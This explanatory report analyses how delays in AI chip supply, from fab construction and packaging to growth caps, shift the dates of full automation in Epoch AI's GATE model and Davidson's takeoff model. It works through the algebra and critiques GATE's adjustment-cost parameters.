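# How much slow chip supply delays modeled dates of full automation

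## What are hardware supply lags, and which date do they delay?

Some forecasts of how soon AI will automate human work start from how much firms spend on AI chips, estimate how much computation those chips can do, and convert that into the share of human tasks that AI systems could take over. Two such models are relevant here. They are the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, published in *GATE* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which underlies Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

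Hardware supply lags are the delays between paying for chips and having them in use. A manufacturer has to build a factory, equip it and learn to run it well, and then someone has to install the finished chips in a building with enough electricity. How much the lags matter depends on how the models calculate dates from chip supply, and on which date you consider.

### From compute to automated tasks

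Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 per year, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 FLOP per year. The compute stock is the total capacity of all AI chips in operation at a given time.

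Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that the raw compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Modellers therefore multiply physical compute by software efficiency and call the product effective compute. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles even if nobody installs new chips.

AI systems use compute for training and for running (inference). A system is trained once and can then be copied without further training, but it uses compute every time it does a task. Up to a point, more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other. In an example from *GATE*, a system trained with 10^30 FLOP that can use a hundred times the usual compute on a hard task performs like one trained with 10^31. Epoch AI limits this substitution to a few orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM,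 is a factor of ten), so a small system cannot do every task just by using more compute for inference.

The step from compute to tasks rests on research into scaling laws, which found that the performance of AI systems improves predictably as their makers use more compute. Davidson borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec: human tasks form a landscape, AI capability is a rising tide, and the valleys flood first. *GATE* puts the same idea into a formula. Let C be effective training compute (with the allowance for extra running compute), T the training requirement for full automation, C₀ the lower level at which AI starts to take over new tasks, and f₀ the share already automated. Between C₀ and T,

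share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀).

Suppose AI does 10% of tasks at the start and T is six OOMs above C₀. Each tenfold increase in C then automates another 15% of all tasks, until AI does them all.

The modeled date depends on how fast AI is assumed to cross the gap between a weaker system and one that can do all cognitive tasks. In one worked example, Davidson sets this gap at six orders of magnitude. He assumes that training spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the compute a dollar buys at 40%, and software efficiency at 40%. These rates add up to 110% a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years. Supply lags affect the first two rates, because extra spending raises compute only if there are chips to buy.

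GATE leaves out a good deal, including the supply of training data. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs in its documentation as conditional forecasts, not Epoch's own predictions, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the qualitative patterns.

### Two definitions and two dates

*GATE* and Davidson's model define full automation differently, so their dates for it mark different events. In *GATE*, full automation arrives when AI can perform essentially every labour task in the economy, and the model doesn't distinguish mental from manual work. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak and second-by-second decisions about what to do next both count, but the physical labour does not. Davidson also requires that AI can "readily" do the task, meaning that firms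 would find it profitable to adapt their work to the system and could do so within a year.

The capability date is when the first AI system able to do all the tasks exists, and the deployment date is when there is enough compute to run such systems in place of the human workforce. Davidson illustrates the gap with an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough compute to run one copy, where nearly everyone still has a job to do. He uses the phrase "could fully automate" only when the compute to replace the workers also exists, so it refers to the deployment date. He also tracks the first year in which the world could run 10 billion such systems.

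*GATE* models deployment by counting "digital workers", which is the compute available for running a task divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. Davidson quotes a standard median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain, or about one H100. If that is right, replacing a workforce of billions would take billions of chips, but the estimate is shaky and better software would lower the requirement.

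A supply lag can delay both dates, but there is no reason to expect it to delay them equally. Reaching the capability date takes one sufficiently large training run, and somebody can get the chips for it by diverting them from other uses. Diversion does not help much with deployment, which needs a large stock of chips across the whole economy. Davidson remarks that if demand for AI chips is large, their supply will be the main limit on how many AIs anyone can run.

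### From the decision to invest to a working chip

The slowest single item is the factory, or fab. The best data on construction times come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites worldwide between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 1.9 years. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. *GATE* bases its range of 1.6 to 2.2 years on these data, although 781 days is closer to 2.1 years.

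A fab's size seems to affect its build time less than one might expect. For the largest fabs, those that can start 100,000 or more wafers a month, VerWey found regional averages between 655 and 731 days. Location matters more, and its effect has grown. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. Figures from the engineering firm Exyte, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, show an even wider gap, with about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte attributes the longer American times to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction.

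VerWey's measure leaves out permits and planning, and it ends when production begins, when a fab makes only a fraction of its eventual output. Engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, and bring more machines into use. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years to reach full output. Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor and had reason to stress the difficulty, but his construction time is fairly close to VerWey's once permits and planning are added to VerWey's figure.

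TSMC's second fab in Arizona is an example of the later part of the sequence. On the company's January earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said that the building was complete, machines would be moved in during 2026, and high-volume production would start in the second half of 2027. Even on this schedule, which TSMC had already moved up, high-volume production starts at least a year and a half after the building was finished.

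Fabs also have to wait for some of their machines. Advanced fabs print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML is cutting the time to build and test one from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. But it has already sold nearly all of its 2027 output, so a new customer's wait depends far more on existing orders than on how long each machine takes to build and test.

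In July, TSMC (2026) gave a longer figure of five to seven years for developing a new manufacturing technology, building capacity for it and ramping it up. Much of that time is research, which customers don't have to wait for if they want more chips of a kind TSMC already makes.

Once a production line is running, an advanced wafer takes some months to pass through it. The chips then go to packaging, which combines AI processors and high-speed memory into a single component. There are fewer firm figures for how long the steps from packaging onward take. Packaging can be the tightest constraint. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. In April, he had said that TSMC was building a pilot line for a new packaging method that processes large panels, and that it expected production "a couple of years later". Memory comes from separate fabs,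 which also take years to build. The final requirements are a data centre and its power supply. Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

Some of these stages overlap, so adding all their durations together would overstate the total lag. Chipmakers order machines while the building goes up, engineers work on yield years before volume production, and developers can build the data centre and its power connection while the chips are still on order. Only construction, installation, ramp-up, wafer processing and packaging have to follow one another. A plant on a new site produces its first chips roughly two to three years after the decision to build, and reaches full output roughly three to five years after it. Slow permits add to these times.

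Existing fabs can increase output sooner than new ones. TSMC is converting production lines from an older generation of chips, known as N5, to the newer N3, and getting more wafers from the fabs it already has. VerWey's data exclude expansions of existing fabs, though leading firms expand them often, so his 1.9-year figure describes only new sites. The first additional chips after a rise in demand may come from existing fabs.

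### Standing lag and response lag

A standing lag is a constant delay that is already part of today's supply. Suppose every household on a street gets a box of vegetables each Friday that the farm picked on Tuesday. The three-day delay causes no shortage, because another box is always on its way. A response lag is the delay before supply growth speeds up after investment rises. If every household now asks for two boxes, the farmer has to sow more land, and until the harvest each household still gets one box, whatever it offers to pay.

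The chips that data centres are now switching on come from factories (fabs) that companies began building years ago, so the past growth of the compute stock already reflects construction times. A forecaster who extends that growth into the future and then adds two years for building fabs counts the same delay twice.

The response lag is the delay that remains when spending jumps above its earlier path. TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year, an increase of roughly a third. TrendForce reported that TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, expected the 2026 spending to contribute little to output that year and only marginally in 2027.

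Foresight shortens a response lag, because a company that sees demand coming can start building before it arrives. TSMC now talks to customers at least two to three years ahead, but it doesn't take their forecasts at face value. Wei said in July that customers are all ambitious, and that when TSMC adds up their forecasts, "all the truth together is not a truth." If a cautious manufacturer discounts the total and the demand turns out to be real, capacity comes late. In the baseline version of *GATE*, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight makes the investment decisions, so this problem never arises.

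### Three ways to model slow supply

Suppose someone owns 100 units of computing capacity, wants 300, and has plenty of money. A modeller can slow this expansion in three ways.

With a fixed delay, hardware ordered today starts work after a set time. If the delay is two years, a buyer who has 100 units and orders 200 more will have 100 for two years and then 300. A fixed delay doesn't limit the size of the order, so it can represent the wait for a building but not a shortage of machines to put in it. It also rules out the early gains that a converted production line can bring.

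A modeller can instead let the price rise with speed, which economists call an adjustment cost. The buyer can then get 300 units as quickly as he likes, but he pays more to get them sooner. If the extra cost per year grows with the square of the pace, doubling the pace quadruples the extra yearly cost but halves the number of years, so the total extra cost doubles. *GATE* uses an adjustment cost that rises even more steeply. This method works well for modelling overtime and competition for scarce equipment, but less well for unavoidable waiting, because no amount of money can build a fab in a month. Epoch AI cites VerWey's construction times in support of its steep cost curve, but those times are measured in days and don't by themselves show what a faster fab would cost.

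The third device is a growth cap, which limits how fast the compute stock can grow however much anyone spends. Under a cap of 30% a year, the buyer has 130 units after one year and 169 after two, and reaches 300 only after about 4.2 years. Unlike with a fixed delay, larger orders take longer to fill. ASML's production plans somewhat resemble a growth cap. The company has capacity for around 65 of its standard EUV machines this year, plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 (ASML, 2026). This capacity limits the number of new machines per year rather than the stock of chips, and ASML is working to raise it.

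## How does a lag in chip supply become a later date?

A two-year wait for chips delays full automation by less than two years, because software keeps improving during the wait. A few lines of algebra show how long the delay is. *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model are more complicated, and their growth rates change from year to year. But both multiply hardware by software and compare the result with a training requirement, so the algebra is a useful check on their dates.

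### Distance divided by speed

Suppose the compute stock grows at a continuous rate h and software efficiency at a continuous rate s. (A quantity that triples every year has a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.) Effective compute is the compute stock times software efficiency. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so effective compute grows at h + s.

Let K be the distance still to cover: the natural logarithm of the training requirement divided by the effective compute of today's largest training run. One order of magnitude is 2.30 in these units. If the largest run keeps the same share of the compute stock, it meets the training requirement after

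K / (h + s) years.

Davidson does the same division in the summary of his report, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published. He takes a gap of four orders of magnitude and assumes that developers cross one of them by giving a single training run a larger share of the world's chips. He divides the other three by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and gets roughly eight years.

The examples below assume that hardware and software each triple every year unless stated otherwise. These rates are illustrative, not forecasts, but they are plausible. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For software, the halving times behind *GATE* imply growth by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5. With both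 tripling, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a target three orders of magnitude away is 3.1 years off, and one eight orders away is 8.4 years off.

### If every chip arrives late

Suppose every chip starts work L years later than it otherwise would have. The compute stock on any given day is then what it would have been L years earlier, so it is smaller by a factor of e^(hL). Software is as good as before. Effective compute has to make up the missing factor while growing at h + s, so the date moves by

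L × h / (h + s) years.

In the illustration, a two-year shift leaves the chip stock at a ninth of what it would have been. Effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so the delay is one year. The delay is only half as long as the shift because software supplies half of the growth. If software improved by only 1.7 times a year, the delay would be about 1.4 years. With no software progress, it would be the full two years, which is the maximum however distant the target is.

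This formula compares late chip arrival with a hypothetical case in which chips arrive immediately. A constant lag therefore adds no delay to a forecast that extrapolates the number of chips already in use.

The formula applies when the lag changes. If a longer queue for packaging added six months to every delivery, the date in the illustration would be three months later. The formula also applies to a forecast that leaves out the lag by treating this year's spending as this year's working chips.

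### If growth speeds up late

For a response lag, let the compute stock grow at h₀ for L years and at the higher rate h₁ after that. At a time t later than L, the logarithm of effective compute has risen by

h₀L + h₁(t − L) + st.

Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the date with the wait:

t = [K + L(h₁ − h₀)] / (h₁ + s).

Had growth risen to h₁ immediately, the date would have been K / (h₁ + s). The difference is

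L × (h₁ − h₀) / (h₁ + s) years.

The delay depends only on how much growth was missed. Suppose the stock of chips doubles each year for two years, then triples each year. After two years it is four times its original size, rather than the nine times it would have reached by tripling from the start, so it is short by a factor of 2.25. With effective compute then growing ninefold a year, making up that factor takes 0.37 years, or a little over four months.

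Even a complete halt in deliveries causes a limited delay. In *GATE*, about 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the stock would shrink during a halt and h₀ would be about −0.3. If deliveries stopped for two years and the stock then tripled annually, a distant target would be delayed by about 1.3 years.

The formula assumes that the stock switches from doubling to tripling on the day the wait ends. In practice, deliveries speed up first, and the stock follows more gradually because it still contains the older chips. At the rates in the illustration, this inertia adds at most two and a half months, leaving the total well under a year. Inertia matters more where growth is slow. In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson gives the example of spending on hardware research. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight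 years to reach even 10% growth.

This assumes that effective compute reaches the threshold after the wait ends. If it gets there sooner, the faster growth comes too late to affect the date. Suppose the threshold is one order of magnitude away. If hardware doubles and software triples each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches the threshold in about 1.3 years. Lengthening the wait from two years to five doesn't change that date. Neither does a new burst of spending, because customers have already ordered most of the chips that will be running by then, from factories that already exist.

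The chips on order therefore determine the date. Slow supply still delays it by the time that immediate tripling would have saved, but here that is a little under three months. With a two-year wait, the same reasoning applies to any target below 36 times today's effective compute, because sixfold annual growth reaches that level in two years.

### If growth has a ceiling

With a growth cap, the shortfall keeps widening for as long as the cap lasts. Suppose the compute stock would grow at h if money were the only limit, but can't grow faster than h_cap. The date moves by

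K / (h_cap + s) − K / (h + s) years.

Unlike the other two formulas, this one contains K, the distance to the target. If the cap holds growth in the stock to 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of ninefold, and reaching any target takes 46% longer. A target three orders of magnitude away takes 4.59 years to reach instead of 3.14, a delay of about 1.4 years. A target eight orders of magnitude away takes 12.25 years instead of 8.38, a delay of about 3.9 years.

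| Supply problem | Delay, target 1 OOM away | Delay, target 3 OOMs away | Delay, target 8 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip arrives two years late | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Two-year wait before growth rises from 2× to 3× a year | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Growth cap of 1.5× a year | 6 months | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |

A fixed lag delays the date by a bounded amount, but the delay from a growth cap increases with the distance to the target. In the illustration, the cap causes a longer delay than a two-year shift in all deliveries once the target is more than about two orders of magnitude away.

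Uncertainty about the training requirement therefore matters much more under a cap than under a two-year wait. Davidson thinks the step from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform them all could take from about one to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. Over that range, the delay from the two-year wait hardly changes, but the delay from the cap grows from six months to nearly four years.

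A response lag is a temporary cap on growth. Each year under the 1.5-times cap delays the target by a little under four months, whether or not the cap is permanent. If the cap lifts after five years, a distant target slips by about 1.6 years in total. Modellers who treat slow chip supply as a lag rather than a permanent cap assume that supply will eventually catch up with spending. Two modellers who disagree on this can get very different dates even if they agree on every construction time.

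The delay also depends on when the cap starts. If the 1.5-times cap began only after three years of tripling, it would delay the target three orders of magnitude away by less than a month, because effective compute would nearly have reached that target by then. It would still delay the target eight orders away by about 2.5 years.

Whitfill and colleagues find this pattern in forecasts of AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill and colleagues compare OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the past trend. With the slowdown, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer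 at 80% because that milestone is farther off, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. Both delays are larger than the cap formula alone would give, because algorithmic progress also slows along with compute in these forecasts.

The contrast between a one-off loss and slower growth isn't specific to chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system with a 39-minute horizon and lets horizons double every 218 days. A one-month horizon is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon would delay it by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. The trend since 2024 appears faster than 218 days per doubling, which would bring all of these dates closer but leave the eight-to-one ratio between the two delays unchanged.

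### If bigger orders take longer

Some lags fall between these cases. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long an AI company has to wait for different amounts of computing capacity. Renting less than $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $3 billion the company needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At around $300 billion it needs new fabs, which take four to five years. The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

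Each wait on this list is a fixed lag, but a company that keeps growing moves down the list and meets longer waits, which has the same effect as slower growth. If a company's compute grows 2.2 times a year, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, each tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years. If the wait also lengthens by a year with each tenfold increase, that increase takes 3.9 years, and compute grows only about 1.8 times a year. The total delay is therefore longer when the company needs more tenfold increases to reach full automation.

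It is uncertain how tight this cap is. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. That cluster would be a little under 100 times the size of OpenAI's compute at the time, so one extra year per factor of ten explains only about two of the five years. The rest presumably comes from delays accumulating as investors wait to see the returns on each expansion before paying for the next, which reflects financial caution as much as a limit on construction.

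The effect could also be smaller. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is typical. Epoch AI also says that waits might lengthen by only four months per factor of ten, which would slow growth only from 2.2 to about 2.0 times a year.

### What the algebra assumes

The algebra's most important assumption is that software progress does not depend on hardware. Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so a shortage probably lowers s as well as h, which would make the delays above too short. In the extreme case where software progress depends only on computing power, a two-year shift in hardware would eventually become a delay of the full two years.

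The formulas also assume that developers turn new chips into better AI immediately. Whitfill and colleagues make the same simplification, but note that some time must pass between obtaining compute, improving algorithms and deploying a system, since training alone takes time. If this extra time is constant, it doesn't change the difference between the dates with and without slow chip supply, because it pushes both back by the same amount.

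The assumption that the largest run uses a constant share of the compute stock is stronger, since a developer may be able to divert chips from other uses. The formulas also give only the date of capability, not of deployment.

Finally, growth rates would change as AI took over more work. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a loop in which AI raises output and speeds up research, which increases the compute and automation available in the next period. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this loop shortens the gap between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them from about 12 years to about five. Faster growth near the end makes a given chip shortage quicker to overcome, but an early shortage also delays the automation that would have sped up growth. The formulas can't show which effect is larger.

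## How does GATE represent slow chip supply, and how far does it move the date?

Epoch AI's GATE model represents slow chip supply only through an adjustment cost, with no construction delay or growth cap. The effect on the date of full automation therefore depends on the budget as well as on the chips. In the examples below, which use the model's default values, doubling the adjustment-cost parameter delays full automation by 3 to 4.5 years if spending keeps pace with the compute stock, and by less than a year if spending is independent of it.

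### Three equations

Let Q be the compute stock and H the computing capacity that a dollar buys at the ordinary price, before any premium for speed. Suppose the chips added in a year would cost I_q dollars at that price. The buyer pays a larger sum, I_Q, which equation 7 of *GATE* gives as

I_Q = Q / (χ a_Q H) × [(1 + a_Q I_q H / Q)^χ − 1].

Q/H is what the whole existing stock would cost at the ordinary price. I_q × H is the capacity of the new chips, and dividing it by Q gives the year's gross additions as a share of the stock, before subtracting chips that wear out. The adjustment timescale a_Q, in years, determines how fast chips can be added before costs start to climb, and the exponent χ determines how steeply costs climb after that.

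If x stands for a_Q times the yearly additions as a share of the stock, the buyer pays the ordinary price multiplied by

[(1 + x)^χ − 1] / (χx).

For very slow expansion this multiple is close to 1.

Equation 8 tracks the stock itself:

dQ/dt = I_q H − δ_Q Q.

GATE adds new chips to the stock as soon as someone pays for them and removes a fraction δ_Q, set at 30% a year. A model with a two-year construction delay would instead add the chips ordered two years earlier. Epoch AI bases the 30% on a study of the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which ran for about 2.8 years on average before failing. Taken literally, that lifetime gives a rate closer to 36%, though replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted longer.

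Equation 12 adds software. With S for software efficiency and C for effective compute,

dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δ_Q C + I_q H S.

Dividing the equation by C gives the h + s from the earlier algebra, where h is the year's gross additions as a share of the stock, minus 0.3. In the equation, better software improves every installed chip, but a better chip design helps only once the new chips arrive, so slow supply also delays the benefit of hardware research.

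Another equation caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year because chips give off heat. That cap is about ten orders of magnitude above the starting stock, too high to matter here.

### The price of speed

By default a_Q is 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4, and χ is 4, with a range of 3 to 5. Just replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year then costs, on average, 2.3 times what the chips would cost if bought without hurry. Adding 100% of the stock in a year costs ten times the unhurried price on average, and the last chip bought costs 27 times that price.

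The table shows the multiple at other speeds, with χ at 4. The last column covers ordinary capital, such as offices and machinery, for which the model uses a much gentler curve.

| Gross additions per year, as a share of the stock | Compute, a_Q = 1 | Compute, a_Q = 2 | Compute, a_Q = 4 | Ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 10 | 39 | 1.5 |
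| 200% | 10 | 39 | 205 | 2 |

The reciprocal of a_Q is the annual rate of additions at which costs become serious, so a_Q isn't a waiting time, even though it is measured in years. With a_Q at 2, that rate is about 50% of the stock a year. Epoch AI takes the two years from VerWey's fab construction times, but the stock can triple annually even if each fab takes two years to build, as long as companies start enough of them.

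Epoch AI chose the value of χ by judgement. It could draw on estimates from the British economy between 1970 and 2000 for ordinary capital, but for chips it assumed substantially steeper costs because it considered the supply chain unusually hard to expand.

The default curve looks too steep compared with recent history. Tripling the stock in a year takes gross additions at a continuous rate of about 1.4, and on the default curve chips added at that rate cost more than 18 times the ordinary price. But the stock tripled in 2025, and buyers paid far less than 18 times the price of an H100 for the same computing power. Part of the mismatch may come from the benchmark price, which is what an H100 sold for during a boom. That price already includes some premium for scarcity, and the model then adds another.

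The paper's parameter table also misstates a result of equation 7. In the table's example, with quadratic costs and a_Q at one year, a buyer who spends the full value of the stock in a year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% seems to be roughly the share left after those costs.

### A worked example from the defaults

GATE starts at the beginning of 2025. The world spends $200 billion a year on compute, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP per year, and the stock is roughly 10^28 FLOP per year. At the ordinary price that stock would cost only $10 billion, so yearly spending is 20 times its value. Call this ratio r. Solving equation 7 for the chips that the money buys gives

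gross additions per year = [(1 + χ a_Q r)^(1/χ) − 1] / a_Q.

With r at 20 and χ at 4, gross additions run at a continuous rate of 2.0, 1.28 or 0.81 a year for a_Q of 1, 2 or 4. Subtracting 0.3 for worn-out chips and adding 0.7 for software, the model's initial rate of software progress, gives effective compute growth of 2.40, 1.68 or 1.21 a year.

The default training requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start (5 × 10^25 FLOP). Extra running compute can replace some of this training compute. By default, running compute can rise to 100,000 times its minimum, which replaces 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute and leaves a gap of 8.3. At the three growth rates above, closing that gap takes about 8, 11 and 16 years.

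The next table repeats the calculation for other values of χ and for a target only three orders of magnitude away.

| Years to full automation | a_Q = 1 | a_Q = 2 | a_Q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 OOMs away, χ = 3 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| 8.3 OOMs away, χ = 4 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| 8.3 OOMs away, χ = 5 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 3 OOMs away, χ = 3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 OOMs away, χ = 4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
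| 3 OOMs away, χ = 5 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.1 |

Here the adjustment cost behaves like a growth cap. At the default χ, each doubling of a_Q increases the time needed to reach a target by about 40%, however long that time is. Raising a_Q from two years to four delays the distant target by 4.4 years and the near one by 1.6 years. Raising χ from 4 to 5 has a somewhat smaller effect, delaying the distant target by 2.8 years and the near one by one year.

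None of these figures comes from running GATE. They assume that spending stays at 20 times the value of the stock throughout and that software keeps improving at its initial rate. They also assume that the largest training run keeps its starting share of the world's compute, about half a percent, although GATE would let it take far more.

The results also depend on the starting stock, which Epoch AI sets at 10^28 FLOP per year. It cites estimates of 10^29 to 3 × 10^29 for all the world's AI hardware, but lowers them because much of that capacity could not in practice go to AI training. If the stock started at 10^29, spending would be only twice its value, and the distant target would take about 17, 21 or 26 years. But the default cost curve would then let the stock grow by only about a quarter each year. If it starts at 10^28, it grows 2.7-fold, close to the tripling that Epoch AI estimates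 for 2025. The starting stock is arguably too small and the cost curve arguably too steep, but their effects roughly cancel out.

The assumption about software is harder to defend. At 0.7 a year for 11 years, software would become nearly 3,000 times as efficient. In GATE, a tenfold gain roughly halves the rate of further progress because ideas get harder to find, and progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling. (The ceiling is 10,000 times today's efficiency in the paper's parameter table, but 100,000 times in the text next to it.) With the lower ceiling and constant spending on software research, the 8, 11 and 16 years become about 9, 16 and 28. Slow chip supply causes a longer delay when software contributes less. The planner could spend more on software research, but in GATE a hundredfold increase would not quite double the rate of progress.

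### Where the money comes from

Holding r at 20 makes the budget depend on the number of chips. If a higher a_Q leaves the world with fewer chips this year, spending in the example also falls next year, which reduces the number of chips further. The delay therefore keeps growing with distance.

It also requires absurdly large budgets. In the default case, spending has to double about every year to keep up with the stock, and after nine years it equals today's entire world output. With a_Q at 1, spending reaches that level after four and a half years, long before the eight years are up. The fast cases in the table therefore need an economy that has already grown enormously.

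If spending instead doubles each year whatever the value of a_Q, then with a_Q at 4 the stock at first grows more slowly than in the default case. But as the stock falls behind, the same budget becomes larger relative to it and pays for faster growth. Eventually the stock grows as quickly as in the default case but stays about 4.4 times smaller. The distant target is then 12.2 years away instead of 11.4, a delay of a little over ten months. With a_Q at 1, it is 10.7 years away. Each doubling of a_Q delays the target three orders of magnitude away by seven to nine months. If software slows down as GATE assumes, each doubling delays the distant target by 12 to 16 months.

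So the same cost curve can produce a delay of months or years. GATE's planner sets spending according to the value of automation, and total output limits the budget, so the model should behave more like the case with an independent budget. This is an inference from the equations, and a real run could differ in either direction. The planner might spend more to shorten the delay, but later automation would also leave a smaller economy to pay for chips, which would lengthen it.

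### What Epoch AI has published

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, it reported in *GATE* that even under conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. That result doesn't give a date for full automation. The only conservative assumption Epoch AI names is a modest return on hardware and software research, and it doesn't report how the result changes with a steeper cost of expanding the chip supply.

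Under GATE's default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI itself lists among the model's unrealistic predictions. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 24%, or $25 trillion in the first year. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, then switched on two optional additions to the model. One lowers the return on research because a firm captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. The other makes investors unsure whether automation will stall at 30% of tasks. Together, the additions reduce the initial investment to about 15% of world output, still far more than anyone spends. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference between these figures and actual investment.

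On GATE's default curve, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $11 trillion a year, a tenth of world output, increases gross additions from 1.28 to 4.3 times the stock per year. The adjustment cost therefore slows growth strongly, since 55 times the money buys only about 3.4 times as many chips. Yet the stock would still grow at least fivefold in the first year, before a plant on a new site could produce any chips. GATE probably understates how much slow supply delays near-term targets, whose dates depend largely on chips already on order.

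The economic results are no more believable in the short run. The default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Fradkin's reason was partly that he could not imagine the world overcoming all the frictions of adjustment in two years.

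Neither the March announcement nor Potlogea and Ho's article reports what happens when a_Q or χ changes. The paper lists severe adjustment costs among the scenarios users might try, but gives no results for them. In March Epoch AI promised a follow-up paper analysing the model's predictions in detail, where such results would fit. Anyone can vary both parameters in the online interactive version, though Epoch AI warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan. It recommends changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result persists.

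### Delays that the model cannot show

Epoch AI solves GATE in one-year steps, so the model can't represent a six-month queue for chip packaging or a shift of a few months in the date of full automation.

Yearly steps may also distort fast growth. In the default example, the stock grows at a net continuous rate of 0.98, which multiplies it by 2.7 in a year. If a program adds the year's chips all at once, the stock only doubles. Treating both hardware and software this way lengthens the example from 11 years to nearly 16, although the gaps between the results for the three values of a_Q stay about the same. Epoch AI says that other ways of dividing up time give similar answers if the steps are short enough, but a year may be too long for growth this fast.

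The planner's foresight also hides some of the delay that slow chip supply could cause. The planner knows from the start how much compute each task will require, and it typically plans 80 years ahead. It also knows the cost curve, and a steep curve makes it cheaper to start early. Leaving aside worn-out chips, quadrupling the stock within one year costs about 18 times the ordinary price on the default settings, while spreading the same expansion over two years costs less than six times the ordinary price. The planner will therefore start early enough to take two years and still have the chips ready on time.

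The baseline model therefore has no response lag. Heavy investment comes before AI earns much, because the planner is certain of the eventual payoff.

The optional uncertainty about automation brings back a little of this lag. A planner who fears that automation will stop at 30% of tasks invests less at first, then has to expand quickly at a high price after learning that it continues. Potlogea and Ho show how this affects growth and investment, but not how far it moves the date of full automation.

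GATE also adds no separate delay for training. The largest training run accumulates compute continuously, and the system can start work on a task as soon as the total is high enough.

### Objections from reviewers and from Epoch AI

Epoch AI lists compute adjustment costs among GATE's highly uncertain inputs. It also concedes that limits on electricity, chip manufacturing capacity and infrastructure could hold back compute "in ways not fully captured by our super-linear investment costs". It expects that modelling these limits explicitly could substantially change the projected timing and extent of AI deployment.

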